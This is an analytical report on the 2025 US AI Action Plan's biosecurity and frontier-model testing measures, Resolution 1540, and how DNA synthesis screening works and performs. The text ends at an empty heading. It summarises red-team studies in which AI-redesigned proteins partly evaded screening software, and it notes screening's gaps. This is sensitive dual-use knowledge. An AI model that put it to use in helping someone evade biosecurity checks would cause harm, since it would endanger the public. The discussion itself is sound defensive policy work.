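# The biosecurity and national-security measures of the 2025 US AI Action Plan, and whether they can replace binding international rules

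## What does the Action Plan order, and what is the binding alternative?

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* is a 28-page policy document on artificial intelligence that the Trump administration released on 23 July 2025. Most of it concerns economic competition, including lighter regulation, faster permits for data centers, and exports of American chips and models. The closing pages address the danger that AI will help someone build a weapon. They propose that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers who check their orders and customers, and that a federal center test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. The plan also proposes that American diplomats resist heavy regulation and Chinese influence in the international bodies that discuss AI.

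In 2004 the UN Security Council addressed a similar danger with Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private actors. A state that fails to do so breaches international law, whoever governs it. No such duty exists specifically for AI. Whether one is necessary depends on what the American measures contain, how well they work and how widely they apply.

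### Who wrote the Plan, and what force it has

President Donald Trump commissioned the Plan three days after taking office. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) gave his advisers for science and technology, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security 180 days to write it. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who held those posts, signed the Plan. Kratsios's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the drafting and oversees implementation, according to the House Science Committee's hearing paper *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The drafters had more than 10,000 public comments to draw on. They arranged their proposals in three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The third includes biosecurity, model testing and the policy toward international bodies.

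The Plan has no legal force. Every proposal in it appears under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", usually with the name of the agency that should take the lead. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's briefing for clients, treats it as non-binding on federal agencies and private companies. An agency head who ignores a recommendation risks the president's displeasure but breaks no law, and the Plan places no obligations on foreign governments. Trump signed three executive orders on the same day that do bind agencies. They cover political bias in the AI models that the government buys, permits for data centers, and AI exports, but not DNA synthesis or testing models for weapons risks.

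So the Plan matters only as far as agencies act on it. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, counted 103 recommendations and looked for public evidence on each as of 27 August 2026. Seven were complete, meaning that an agency had published the recommended output. Another 54 were partly in place and nine were in progress, while the audit could verify nothing on the remaining 33. Biosecurity was one of the areas with little verified progress. The audit found neither a new government-wide mechanism for enforcing DNA screening nor a channel for suppliers to warn one another about customers, though it acknowledged that some work might not be public. The White House issued a new screening policy on 5 November 2026, after the audit closed.

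### What the Plan recommends on biosecurity

"Invest in Biosecurity" says that AI will bring cures and new industrial uses of biology but could also create new ways to obtain harmful pathogens. Its remedy mostly targets the step where a design becomes physical material, rather than AI itself. Researchers routinely order custom DNA or RNA from commercial suppliers, or make it in their own laboratory with a benchtop synthesizer. In synthesis screening, the supplier checks each order before making or shipping anything. It looks for sequences of concern, which are DNA or RNA sequences linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and checks that the customer is who they claim to be.

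The first of three recommendations is to require "all institutions receiving Federal funding for scientific research" to use suppliers and machines that robustly screen sequences and verify customers. The White House wants the government to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", which is a criticism of the existing rules. Under a 2024 framework, funded laboratories had to buy from suppliers who attested that they screened, so the rules relied on the suppliers' own word.

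This recommendation names no lead agency, although many agencies fund research and each has its own grant conditions. It also places the duty on the buyer, so it affects suppliers only through the customers they might lose, and it does not cover companies that pay for their own research.

The funding condition also predates the Plan. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary by Melissa Hopkins from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, traces it to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Trump revoked that order in January 2025 but renewed the funding condition a few months later in Executive Order 14292. Unlike most of the Plan, this recommendation was therefore backed by an executive order. Order 14292 required a revised framework by about 1 August 2025, but a year after that date the Wilson Center could find no replacement.

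OSTP leads the second recommendation, which is to bring government and industry together to design a way for suppliers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. Sharing would help because each supplier knows little about other suppliers' customers, but it could expose commercial secrets. Hopkins proposed that NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, choose a third party to hold the shared records, so that no supplier could inspect a competitor's orders. She expected that Congress would have to pay for it.

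The third recommendation is for national security agencies, research institutions and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to work together to build and maintain evaluations of AI models. CAISI is a testing unit inside NIST, the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it new tasks in June 2025. It became CAISSI in 2026, but this report uses CAISI throughout.

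The recommendation does not mention biology. It repeats, word for word, a sentence from the part on frontier models one page earlier, and only its place under the biosecurity heading connects it to biology. The drafters left CAISI to decide which biological risks to test for and how. Hopkins urged the center to concentrate on abilities that could contribute to a pandemic, because dozens of tests for lesser harms would be expensive and distract from larger risks.

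### What the Plan recommends on frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The White House gives both a protective and a strategic reason for testing them. The strategic reason is that American companies lead, so the dangers in their models today show what foreign adversaries will soon possess. Testing therefore gives less warning if that lead shrinks.

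CAISI leads the main task, which is to evaluate frontier systems for national-security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". Other agencies are to contribute their expertise on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI also leads a study of foreign AI systems in the American economy, including critical infrastructure. The study should examine hidden "backdoors" and foreign influence, as well as how capable the rival systems are and how widely Americans have adopted them. NIST, CAISI, the Departments of Energy and Defense and the intelligence agencies should also give priority to hiring leading AI researchers. The last recommendation is to build and update evaluations, in a sentence that the plan repeats under biosecurity.

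The phrase "in partnership" matters because nothing in this part of the Plan obliges a company to hand over a model, defines a result that counts as a failure, or gives an official the power to delay a release. Lutnick had already told CAISI to work through voluntary agreements with companies, according to the House Science Committee's list of the center's tasks. The Plan's first pillar, which supports open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision), likewise calls the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer". Under the Plan, test results can inform that decision but cannot overrule it.

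### What the Plan recommends on international bodies

"Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the shortest of these parts, contains a single recommendation. The Departments of State and Commerce should use the American position in international bodies to argue for approaches to AI that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". The bodies listed are the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union and ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses. In the administration's view, too many of their efforts on AI have favored burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have been influenced by Chinese companies with an interest in standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

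The Plan tells the United States to argue its case within these bodies and does not propose leaving any of them. This part of the Plan does not mention weapons. Its wording does not rule out American support for a binding rule against AI-assisted weapons-making, though its tone suggests little interest in one. Michael Depp, commenting in *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition of the Plan from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), saw little new in substance. He wrote that Washington had long been skeptical of enforceable UN rules on AI and had itself proposed non-binding codes, such as a political declaration on the military use of AI.

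The neighboring part on export controls is more explicit about method. The White House wants agreements among groups of allies on AI technology, "avoiding the sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies". Allies who undercut American controls could face secondary tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export law to certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. The biosecurity part contains no equivalent threat, only the hope that the United States will work with allies and partners to secure adoption abroad once American screening tools and enforcement have matured.

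### Resolution 1540 and the Biological Weapons Convention

The older treaties on weapons of mass destruction did not deal adequately with terrorist groups that wanted such weapons. The United States and Britain began work on a Security Council resolution to fill the gap, then brought in France, Russia and China, the other permanent members, before putting a draft to the full Council. After several months of negotiation, the fifteen members adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April 2004. *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004), a briefing from the London institute Chatham House, describes the negotiation.

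The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) has twelve operative paragraphs, the numbered ones that follow the preamble, and the verbs in them matter. Where the Council "decides" that states shall do something, it creates an obligation. Where it "calls upon" them, it urges. The main obligations are in the first three paragraphs:

- Under paragraph 1, states must give no support of any kind to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.
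- Under paragraph 2, they must adopt and enforce effective laws that forbid non-state actors to do these things, to attempt them, or to assist or finance them.
- Under paragraph 3, they must set up domestic controls over the weapons and over "related materials". The controls include accounting and security for such items, physical protection, border and police measures, and export rules with civil or criminal penalties.

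Paragraph 4 created a committee of the Council, initially for no more than two years, to report on implementation. It "calls upon" states to send that committee a first report within six months, so even the reporting is a request. Paragraph 5 bars any interpretation of the resolution that conflicts with the existing weapons treaties. Most of the remaining text encourages states to draw up control lists, help one another with legislation, and inform industry of its obligations.

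Two definitions determine how far the resolution extends to AI. A non-state actor is any individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned, which Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read as wide enough to include ordinary companies. Every state must therefore already have laws against anyone making a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. "Related materials" is narrower, covering only materials, equipment and technology that could be used to make such weapons and that are already subject to a multilateral treaty or arrangement or on a national control list. The controls in paragraph 3 apply to an AI model or a benchtop synthesizer only if it is on such a list. The resolution contains no duty to test models, screen DNA orders or supervise developers, and a counterpart for AI would have to add such duties.

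Resolution 1540 binds states without their signature because its force comes from the UN Charter. Article 39 lets the Security Council determine that something threatens international peace. The Council made that finding about weapons proliferation in the first line of the resolution's preamble, then declared that it was acting under Chapter VII, the Charter's chapter on enforcement. All UN members have agreed in advance, under Article 25, to "accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council", and Article 103 gives those obligations priority over their other treaties. The Council's fifteen governments can therefore make law for all members in months, whereas a treaty takes years.

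Several states disliked this. The Council normally responds to a particular crisis, and before 2004 it had laid down general rules like these only once, in the counter-terrorism Resolution 1373 after the attacks of 11 September 2001. India objected that the Council was assuming legislative powers and asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" Pakistan feared that a Chapter VII text could justify the use of force against states that did not comply. Britain replied that any enforcement would need a new Council decision, and the United States also said that the draft was not about enforcement. A state that neglects Resolution 1540 therefore breaches international law but faces no automatic penalty.

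The Biological Weapons Convention is the older and broader prohibition. It has been in force since 26 March 1975 and has 189 states parties, by the count in *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of such weapons. In Article I of the Convention, parties agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain them. Article III forbids parties to transfer the weapons or help anyone else obtain them. Article IV comes closest to Resolution 1540, since it requires each party to take the national measures needed to prohibit and prevent these activities on its territory. A party that suspects a breach can ask the Security Council to investigate. The Convention has no verification system because its parties have never agreed on one.

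Both instruments apply whatever tools a weapon-maker uses, including AI. But as of early December 2026, no binding international instrument deals specifically with the misuse of AI to make weapons. The closest negotiation concerns a different problem, lethal autonomous weapons, in which AI is part of the weapon itself. On 21 November 2026, 128 states agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument on these systems, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a binding ban. Because the United States, Russia and others were opposed, it remains undecided whether the instrument will be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

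### Five questions for judging a substitute

Domestic and allied measures could have the same effect as a binding duty, even if they take a very different form. Whether they do depends on five questions, which also apply to a treaty or a resolution.

1. Whom does the measure cover? A condition on federal grants covers institutions that receive federal grants. If the people most likely to cause harm fall outside a rule, strict enforcement inside it helps little.
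2. Is it legally required? A company that volunteers its model for testing can stop volunteering. Between that and a binding duty lie contract terms, executive orders and statutes, each with a different group of people who must obey and a different price for refusing.
3. Does anyone check? Legal force and verification are separate things. The Biological Weapons Convention has bound its parties for half a century without inspectors, and a domestic policy with real audits could be the stronger of the two on this point.
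4. Does it outlast a change of government? Biden's Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. After its revocation, White House advisers had to review everything that agencies had done under it, with a view to suspending or rescinding whatever stood in the way of the new policy. The DNA-screening condition survived only because the new president chose to renew it. A state can leave the Biological Weapons Convention too, but only if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.
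5. Does it reach actors abroad? DNA suppliers and AI developers work in many countries, and an open-weight model crosses a border as easily as any other file. American rules reach foreign actors through trade, funding or persuasion. A Chapter VII resolution reaches them through their own governments, if those governments carry it out.

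## How does DNA synthesis screening work, and how well does it detect dangerous orders?

A screening rule that covered every supplier could still fail if the screening missed dangerous orders. In published tests, screening did well at detecting natural sequences that experts already agree are dangerous. There is less evidence on how well it detects sequences for proteins redesigned with AI, and very little on how well people judge the orders that the software flags.

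### Why governments focus on synthesis

A genetic design on a computer cannot infect anyone until someone turns it into DNA or RNA. *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), by the research institute RAND Europe, calls screening "a critical point of control" for this reason. AI has strengthened the case for screening. Design software can run on a private computer, where its developer cannot see how it is used, but the supplier sees the order whichever software produced it, along with the customer's name, payment and delivery address.

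Controlling samples of live pathogens is no longer a sufficient safeguard by itself. A pathogen's genetic material can now come from a supplier instead of a live culture (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*).

Suppliers began screening before any government required it. In 2009, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which has since grown to 34 members. They agreed to screen sequences and customers, keep records, refuse or report suspicious orders, and follow the relevant regulations. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for screening to be required by law. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*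 (2026), a notice from the Foundation for American Innovation, which helped organize the letter. The AI companies have an interest in such a law because supplier screening could stop some of what their own safeguards miss.

### What happens to an order

When a researcher orders a gene, the supplier's software compares the sequence with a database of sequences of concern. The US government's 2010 guidance recommended a "best match" method, which many tools have since refined. Under this method, the software moves a fixed-length window along the ordered sequence and looks for the closest known sequence at each position. It also compares the protein that the DNA would encode. If the closest match belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin, the software flags the order, unless an unregulated organism has the same sequence.

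The company also checks who the customer is. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of guidance issued in 2024 by the US government, the British government, the IGSC and the International Organization for Standardization. All four call for identity checks on every customer, usually at the first order. The company collects a name, contact details, a delivery address and an institution, confirms that they are consistent, and looks for the name on government watchlists.

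Most orders go no further. In a typical stream of orders, software flags fewer than 5%, and the company makes and ships the rest.

Legitimate customers can also trigger a flag, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need genes from dangerous organisms. The company therefore follows a flag with a second, stricter check, asking for evidence that the customer does legitimate research and has a legitimate use for the sequence. This evidence can include publications, grants, government permits or the signature of the institution's biosafety officer. A human reviewer then approves the order, asks for more information or refuses. Under the 2024 US framework, suppliers were also supposed to report suspicious orders to the FBI and keep their records, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Records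 are useful because an order that looked innocent when it arrived may look suspicious after an incident.

Human review is the hardest part to standardize. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that customers asked to explain their purpose often write only "research purposes". Longer answers can be just as hard to judge, because an expert on one pathogen may know little about another. Some reputable laboratories have no formal approval process, so a supplier that insisted on a biosafety officer's signature would turn away legitimate scientists.

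Human review also accounts for most of the cost of screening. Acelas and colleagues cite earlier research that put the cost of checking a flagged order at £0.53 for the sequence and £73 for the customer. Estimates vary widely. RAND assumed €100 per flagged order but noted that some companies report about $20.

AI may reduce the cost of screening customers. Acelas and colleagues created 41 customer profiles based on real researchers, had five language models collect evidence on them, and compared the results with those of two human experts. The best model reached the right conclusion in 90.2% of checks and the humans in 89.0%, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample this size. Screening with that model cost $1.18 per customer, including human review of its findings, compared with $14.04 for people working without AI. The profiles in this comparison belonged to researchers with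 public track records, so the results are little evidence of how well either method works when a customer lies. Acelas and colleagues recommend that a person make the final decision.

### False alarms and missed orders

The sensitivity of screening software is the share of sequences of concern that it flags, so software with 95% sensitivity misses one in twenty. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sequences that it flags.

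*Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind NIST test of six screening tools on 999 sequences, about half of them of concern and the rest harmless. Every tool flagged at least 95% of the sequences of concern and classified at least 97% of all sequences correctly. False-alarm rates ranged from zero to 3.3%. All six tools matched NIST's classification on 92% of the sequences, and a majority vote among them would have classified every sequence correctly.

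Harmless relatives of dangerous organisms cause many of the false alarms. About half of the false alarms in the NIST test came from a single harmless strain of *E. coli* that is widely used in laboratories and shares much of its DNA with strains that cause disease.

Even a screening tool with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms, because sequences of concern are rare in real orders. If 100 of 10,000 ordered sequences were of concern, a tool with 95% sensitivity and a 3% false-alarm rate would flag 95 of them and miss five. It would also flag 297 of the 9,900 harmless sequences, so about three flags in four would be mistaken. Most of the 95 correct flags would probably also be for legitimate customers' orders. A reviewer may go months without seeing a malicious order, and Laird and colleagues warn that this sort of burden is a security risk because tired reviewers may overlook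 a real threat.

The NIST figures are also a best case, because the agency chose clear examples. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* describes a project to settle the harder cases. The project ran four screening systems on 1.1 million sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins, their uncontrolled relatives and other sources. The systems agreed on a little over 80% of the sequences. Much of the difficulty is deciding what counts as dangerous. A pathogen has many genes that keep it alive but have no direct role in disease, and close relatives often share them. The project drew up common rules for viruses that could cause a pandemic, for controlled toxins and for several classes of low-risk genes.

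NIST also did not test suppliers. Two companies can run the same software with different settings and get different results, and even when the software correctly flags an order, a reviewer can still approve a customer who should have been refused.

### Why shorter sequences cost more to screen

US guidance long asked suppliers to screen sequences of 200 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code). The threshold is now falling to 50. Longer genes are built from shorter pieces, so a high threshold leaves part of the market unscreened. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* reports that respondents to a government consultation on the change broadly favored a screening window of 40 to 50 nucleotides, though some worried about the cost of broader screening.

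All six tools in the NIST test can already screen sequences as short as 50 nucleotides. The obstacle is that more harmless orders will match something dangerous by chance, because a shorter sequence contains less information. Similarly, a three-word phrase turns up in more books than a full paragraph does.

*A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid orders* (Gemler, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly flags add up when screening covers shorter sequences. The same group had previously found that moving from 200 nucleotides to 50 raised the share of flagged sequences by about two percentage points. A company that sells whole genes at around $0.23 per letter can manage that increase. But suppliers also sell short fragments in pools of more than 600,000, for less than $0.0006 per letter. Two percent of such a pool is 12,000 extra flags,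 on fragments that sell for about three cents each, so no supplier could afford to have a person review every flag.

Gemler and colleagues propose that screening software assess an order as a whole, estimating how much of a dangerous gene or genome its fragments cover together, rather than flagging each fragment separately. They demonstrated two tools that do this, and both generally distinguished controlled organisms from their harmless relatives. However, the test used published genomes, while real orders contain many mutated and designed sequences.

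### Proteins redesigned with AI

Most screening software flags orders that resemble known dangerous sequences. Biologists use AI design tools to create proteins that differ from anything in nature, and such a tool might produce a version of a harmful protein that the software could miss because it no longer resembles the original.

In a computer-based study, a Microsoft-led team used AI to redesign proteins of concern and tested whether screening software would flag the results (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*, 2025). The software had gaps, and its developers wrote updates to close them. Four commercial DNA synthesis companies took part, and the updates greatly improved detection, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on the website of Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific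 officer and one of the researchers.

The *Science* study did not establish that the redesigned proteins would work. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues examined that question in the laboratory with harmless proteins. Their results suggest that the design tools they tested may not be good enough to change a protein so much that it escapes the updated software while preserving its function.

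In a 2026 follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues split about 5,500 sequences from the earlier project into fragments of various lengths and ran them through four updated tools, along with harmless sequences for comparison. Without further changes, two of the tools robustly detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, well below the 200-nucleotide minimum that the 2024 US framework initially set for screening. The other two tools also improved after upgrades.

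The tools still differed at 50 nucleotides, with scores ranging from about 0.5 to 0.8. The scores measure how closely each tool's flags matched the right answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 means no relationship and −1 means every answer is wrong. A supplier's choice of software therefore matters, and a tool that does well on natural sequences may not do as well on designed ones.

These results are encouraging but narrow. The researchers used redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had already flagged at full length. They therefore measured whether the tools still detect such sequences when they are shorter, not how often software detects AI-designed proteins in general. Several of the researchers work for companies that make screening tools or sell DNA. The underlying data are available only on request, which is a sensible precaution but slows independent checks.

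Screening may become less effective as AI protein design improves. Wittmann and colleagues warn that existing software would become ineffective if AI could design working proteins with very little resemblance to natural ones, which current design tools seem largely unable to do. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, the developers of SecureDNA, one of the six tools that NIST tested, say that screening may prevent widespread access to credible pandemic agents "for many years", but that advances in protein design will gradually undermine it.

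### Proposed improvements

The most ambitious proposal is to screen for what a sequence does instead of what it looks like. A group from universities, government laboratories, DNA makers and screening companies argues in *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) that this is possible because the constraints on working proteins leave patterns that an AI model can learn. A protein must fold into a suitable shape and fit its target, and very few possible sequences do both.

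Software would need only to rule out specific harmful functions, not predict everything a protein does, and a small model could specialize in each function. Abel and colleagues would start with protein toxins, because scientists understand their mechanisms comparatively well. They would run the new models alongside the existing software. If a model could not confidently rule out the harmful function it checks for, a person would review the order.

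Most data on protein function comes from natural proteins and their close variants, so nobody knows how reliable function predictions would be for very different designs. Short fragments may not contain enough information to reveal a function. The training data could itself be misused to cause harm, so Abel and colleagues want secure institutions to hold it and suppliers to receive only the finished models. Some tools already include elements of function prediction, but as of July 2026 no system built mainly on it was ready for use, according to Wittmann and colleagues.

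NIST plans to produce new benchmark test sets every month and have international organizations administer them to suppliers without revealing the answers. This would test each supplier's own installation of its screening tool, which the comparison of six tools did not do. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends that lawmakers base enforceable requirements on these benchmarks.

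Laird and colleagues suggested pass marks of at least 95% sensitivity and 75% accuracy on a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences. A supplier could meet both marks while flagging almost half of the harmless sequences. The low accuracy threshold is reasonable because missing a dangerous order is worse than raising a false alarm, but it does little to discourage software that would overwhelm reviewers.

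Watermarking would attach information to a design before it reaches the supplier. Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, a proof of concept, places a hidden pattern in AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. A supplier with the right key could confirm that the pattern is present and matches what the customer has said. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's September 2026 commentary *Innovation Enables Responsibility* suggests building the watermark into design tools that have other safeguards against misuse, so that its presence would indicate that a sequence is probably safe.

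A missing watermark would prove nothing, because natural sequences have none and neither do designs from tools whose developers do not take part. Watermarking could help suppliers clear legitimate AI-designed orders faster, but they would still have to screen everything else.

### Is synthesis the right place to intervene?

Some biosecurity experts doubt that synthesis deserves so much attention. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that there are many ways to modify DNA without having it made from scratch, and that rules on synthesis do not cover them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("US issues new rules on synthetic DNA") (Wang Fang, China Science Daily, 2026) reports her comments, drawing on an article in *Science*. Gronvall considers screening necessary but "only one of many tools". She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural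 or deliberate.

Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted in the same article, also sees weaknesses in the new American policy but welcomes it because it will make misuse harder. This is plausible, since other routes may demand skills, equipment or materials that a would-be attacker lacks, and a refused order can alert the authorities. In RAND's economic model, screening discourages casual misuse and forces a determined attacker to make more attempts.

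Gronvall's objection is stronger against relying on screening alone than against screening itself, because the checks cost little compared with the harm they might prevent. RAND estimated that mandatory screening in the European Union would bring about €6 in benefits for every €1 spent. That figure depends on assumptions about rare catastrophes that nobody can estimate well. Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder that promotes DNA screening, helped pay for the study.

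RAND's model is more informative about how policies compare than about their total benefits. It estimates net benefits of €193 million a year for voluntary screening, €1.1 billion if screening were a condition of public research funding, and €4.6 billion if it were mandatory for everyone. The benefits grow faster than coverage because each supplier that does not screen gives an attacker another chance. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030, which treat coverage and accuracy as separate problems. They call for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests.

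## What do US screening rules require, and whom do they cover?

American rules on synthesis screening are conditions on federal research funding. By October 2027, a laboratory with federal life-science funding will have to buy its synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that meet government standards. A company that pays for its own research may still buy from anyone. This approach corresponds to the middle option in RAND's European model, between voluntary screening and a rule for everyone.

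### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

US screening policy has mostly reacted to events. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* recounts that after scientists synthesized poliovirus in 2002, private developers wrote screening software for companies to use voluntarily. In 2010, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the first comprehensive federal guidance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The guidance described suppliers' basic responsibilities, but compliance was voluntary.

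HHS revised this advice in 2023 but kept compliance voluntary. The new version, the Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), addressed customers as well as suppliers. It also recommended expanding screening beyond regulated organisms, eventually to every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

In April 2024, OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) tied federal life-science funding to buying from suppliers that attested to screening. A statement on the supplier's own website was enough, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide for suppliers, *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2025).

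*Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, pointed out the weakness of such statements in July 2025, the same month as the Action Plan.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, giving OSTP until early August to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework. Most of the order concerns dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful, but it also added penalties, which the framework lacked. PolicyRisk's *Crackdown*, a summary of the order, describes the terms that agencies must write into every life-science grant and contract. Compliance becomes "material" to payment, a violation by one researcher can count as a violation by the institution, and violators can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years. The order also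 called for a strategy on buyers who receive no federal money, according to the Washington Examiner article.

OSTP missed its 90-day deadline, which fell eleven days after the Action Plan appeared. For more than a year, the 2024 framework remained the latest version even though it was officially due for replacement. In September 2026 ASPR, the part of HHS responsible for emergency preparedness, still had a notice on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* saying that agencies would revise or replace the framework. In a letter to OSTP dated 24 June, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked whether the administration was considering tighter rules and what further authority it needed from Congress.

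### What the 2026 policy requires

The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), by Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan, describes the policy in detail. Recipients of federal life-science funding, and subrecipients they share it with, must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from "Adherent Suppliers". The Department of Health and Human Services, working with the Department of Agriculture, will keep a public list of these suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), a guide from the CITI Program, which trains research staff in compliance.

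To get on the list, a supplier must do four things:

- send applicable orders of 50 or more nucleotides to a "Screener" that NIST has verified;
- verify who its customers are;
- report flagged orders to federal authorities;
- keep screening records and customer correspondence for at least eight years.

A manufacturer, a reseller and an outside screening company can meet these requirements together, so a small DNA maker does not have to build its own screening system.

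The largest change from 2024 is that a government agency will check the screening. NIST will write the standards for screening and customer verification, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also "red-team" screeners and suppliers, testing them as an adversary would. A common list should make results more consistent across screening tools. Wang Fang quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

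Verified screeners, not just suppliers, will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. A supplier reluctant to lose a customer will therefore no longer decide alone whether the government hears about an order. But most flags concern legitimate scientists, so the reports will be useful only if the authorities have enough staff to sort through them. NIST is to standardize the reporting procedures and deadlines.

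Benchtop synthesizers need a different kind of control because no supplier sees what the user makes. The 2024 framework covered the sale of the machine. The 2026 policy also covers its use, requiring the machine to block any job that a verified screener has not authorized. The machine may work offline only to a limited extent, under conditions that NIST has verified.

The penalties come from Order 14292. NTI explains that the policy ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. The word "material" in the order matters because the Act applies only to falsehoods that could affect whether the government pays. A university that knowingly buys from suppliers outside the list while certifying that it complies could therefore lose its grants and face a fraud case with triple damages. The Act also lets insiders sue on the government's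 behalf and keep part of any money recovered, which gives laboratory staff a reason to report forbidden purchases.

The policy phases in over 340 days and takes full effect in October 2027. At the end of November 2026, the CITI Program still described NIST's standards and the public list as forthcoming. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, reports that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium had not yet determined how to fit the policy into its own protocol. It also notes that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI models or biological design software.

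### One purchase, three buyers

Suppose that three laboratories order the same gene for diagnostic tests in November 2027, when the policy is fully in force. The gene is 1,500 nucleotides long and comes from a controlled pathogen.

The first laboratory belongs to an American university with federal life-science grants, so it must choose an Adherent Supplier. The supplier sends the sequence to a verified screener, which flags it and notifies the authorities. The supplier checks the customer, concludes that the purpose is legitimate, ships the gene, and keeps the records until at least November 2035. The duty falls on the institution that receives federal money, so it appears to apply even if a private foundation paid for this experiment. ARI had urged OSTP to cover whole institutions in this way, arguing that it would speed up the adoption of screening across the market.

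The second laboratory belongs to an American company that has never taken a federal grant, so it does not have to use an Adherent Supplier. If it does, the supplier may run the same checks on its order, since screening every customer may be simpler, but according to NTI nothing requires this. Other laws still apply. The Federal Select Agent Program, for example, regulates certain dangerous pathogens and toxins regardless of who funds the work, and violations carry legal penalties. The Congressional Research Service describes that program as an exception, because the United States has no overarching biosafety and biosecurity law with enforceable penalties.

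The third laboratory is in another country and has local funding and a local supplier. The American policy does not apply to it, so that country's rules and the supplier's own practice determine whether anyone screens the order. If it were working under part of an American grant, it would be a subrecipient, and the buying rule should apply. The policy may also affect foreign suppliers that want American university customers, since they will need to be on the list.

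The sequence is equally dangerous in all three cases. Agencies can attach conditions to their own grants without asking Congress, but a funding condition is poorly matched to the threat, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a federal grant first.

### Criticisms and replies

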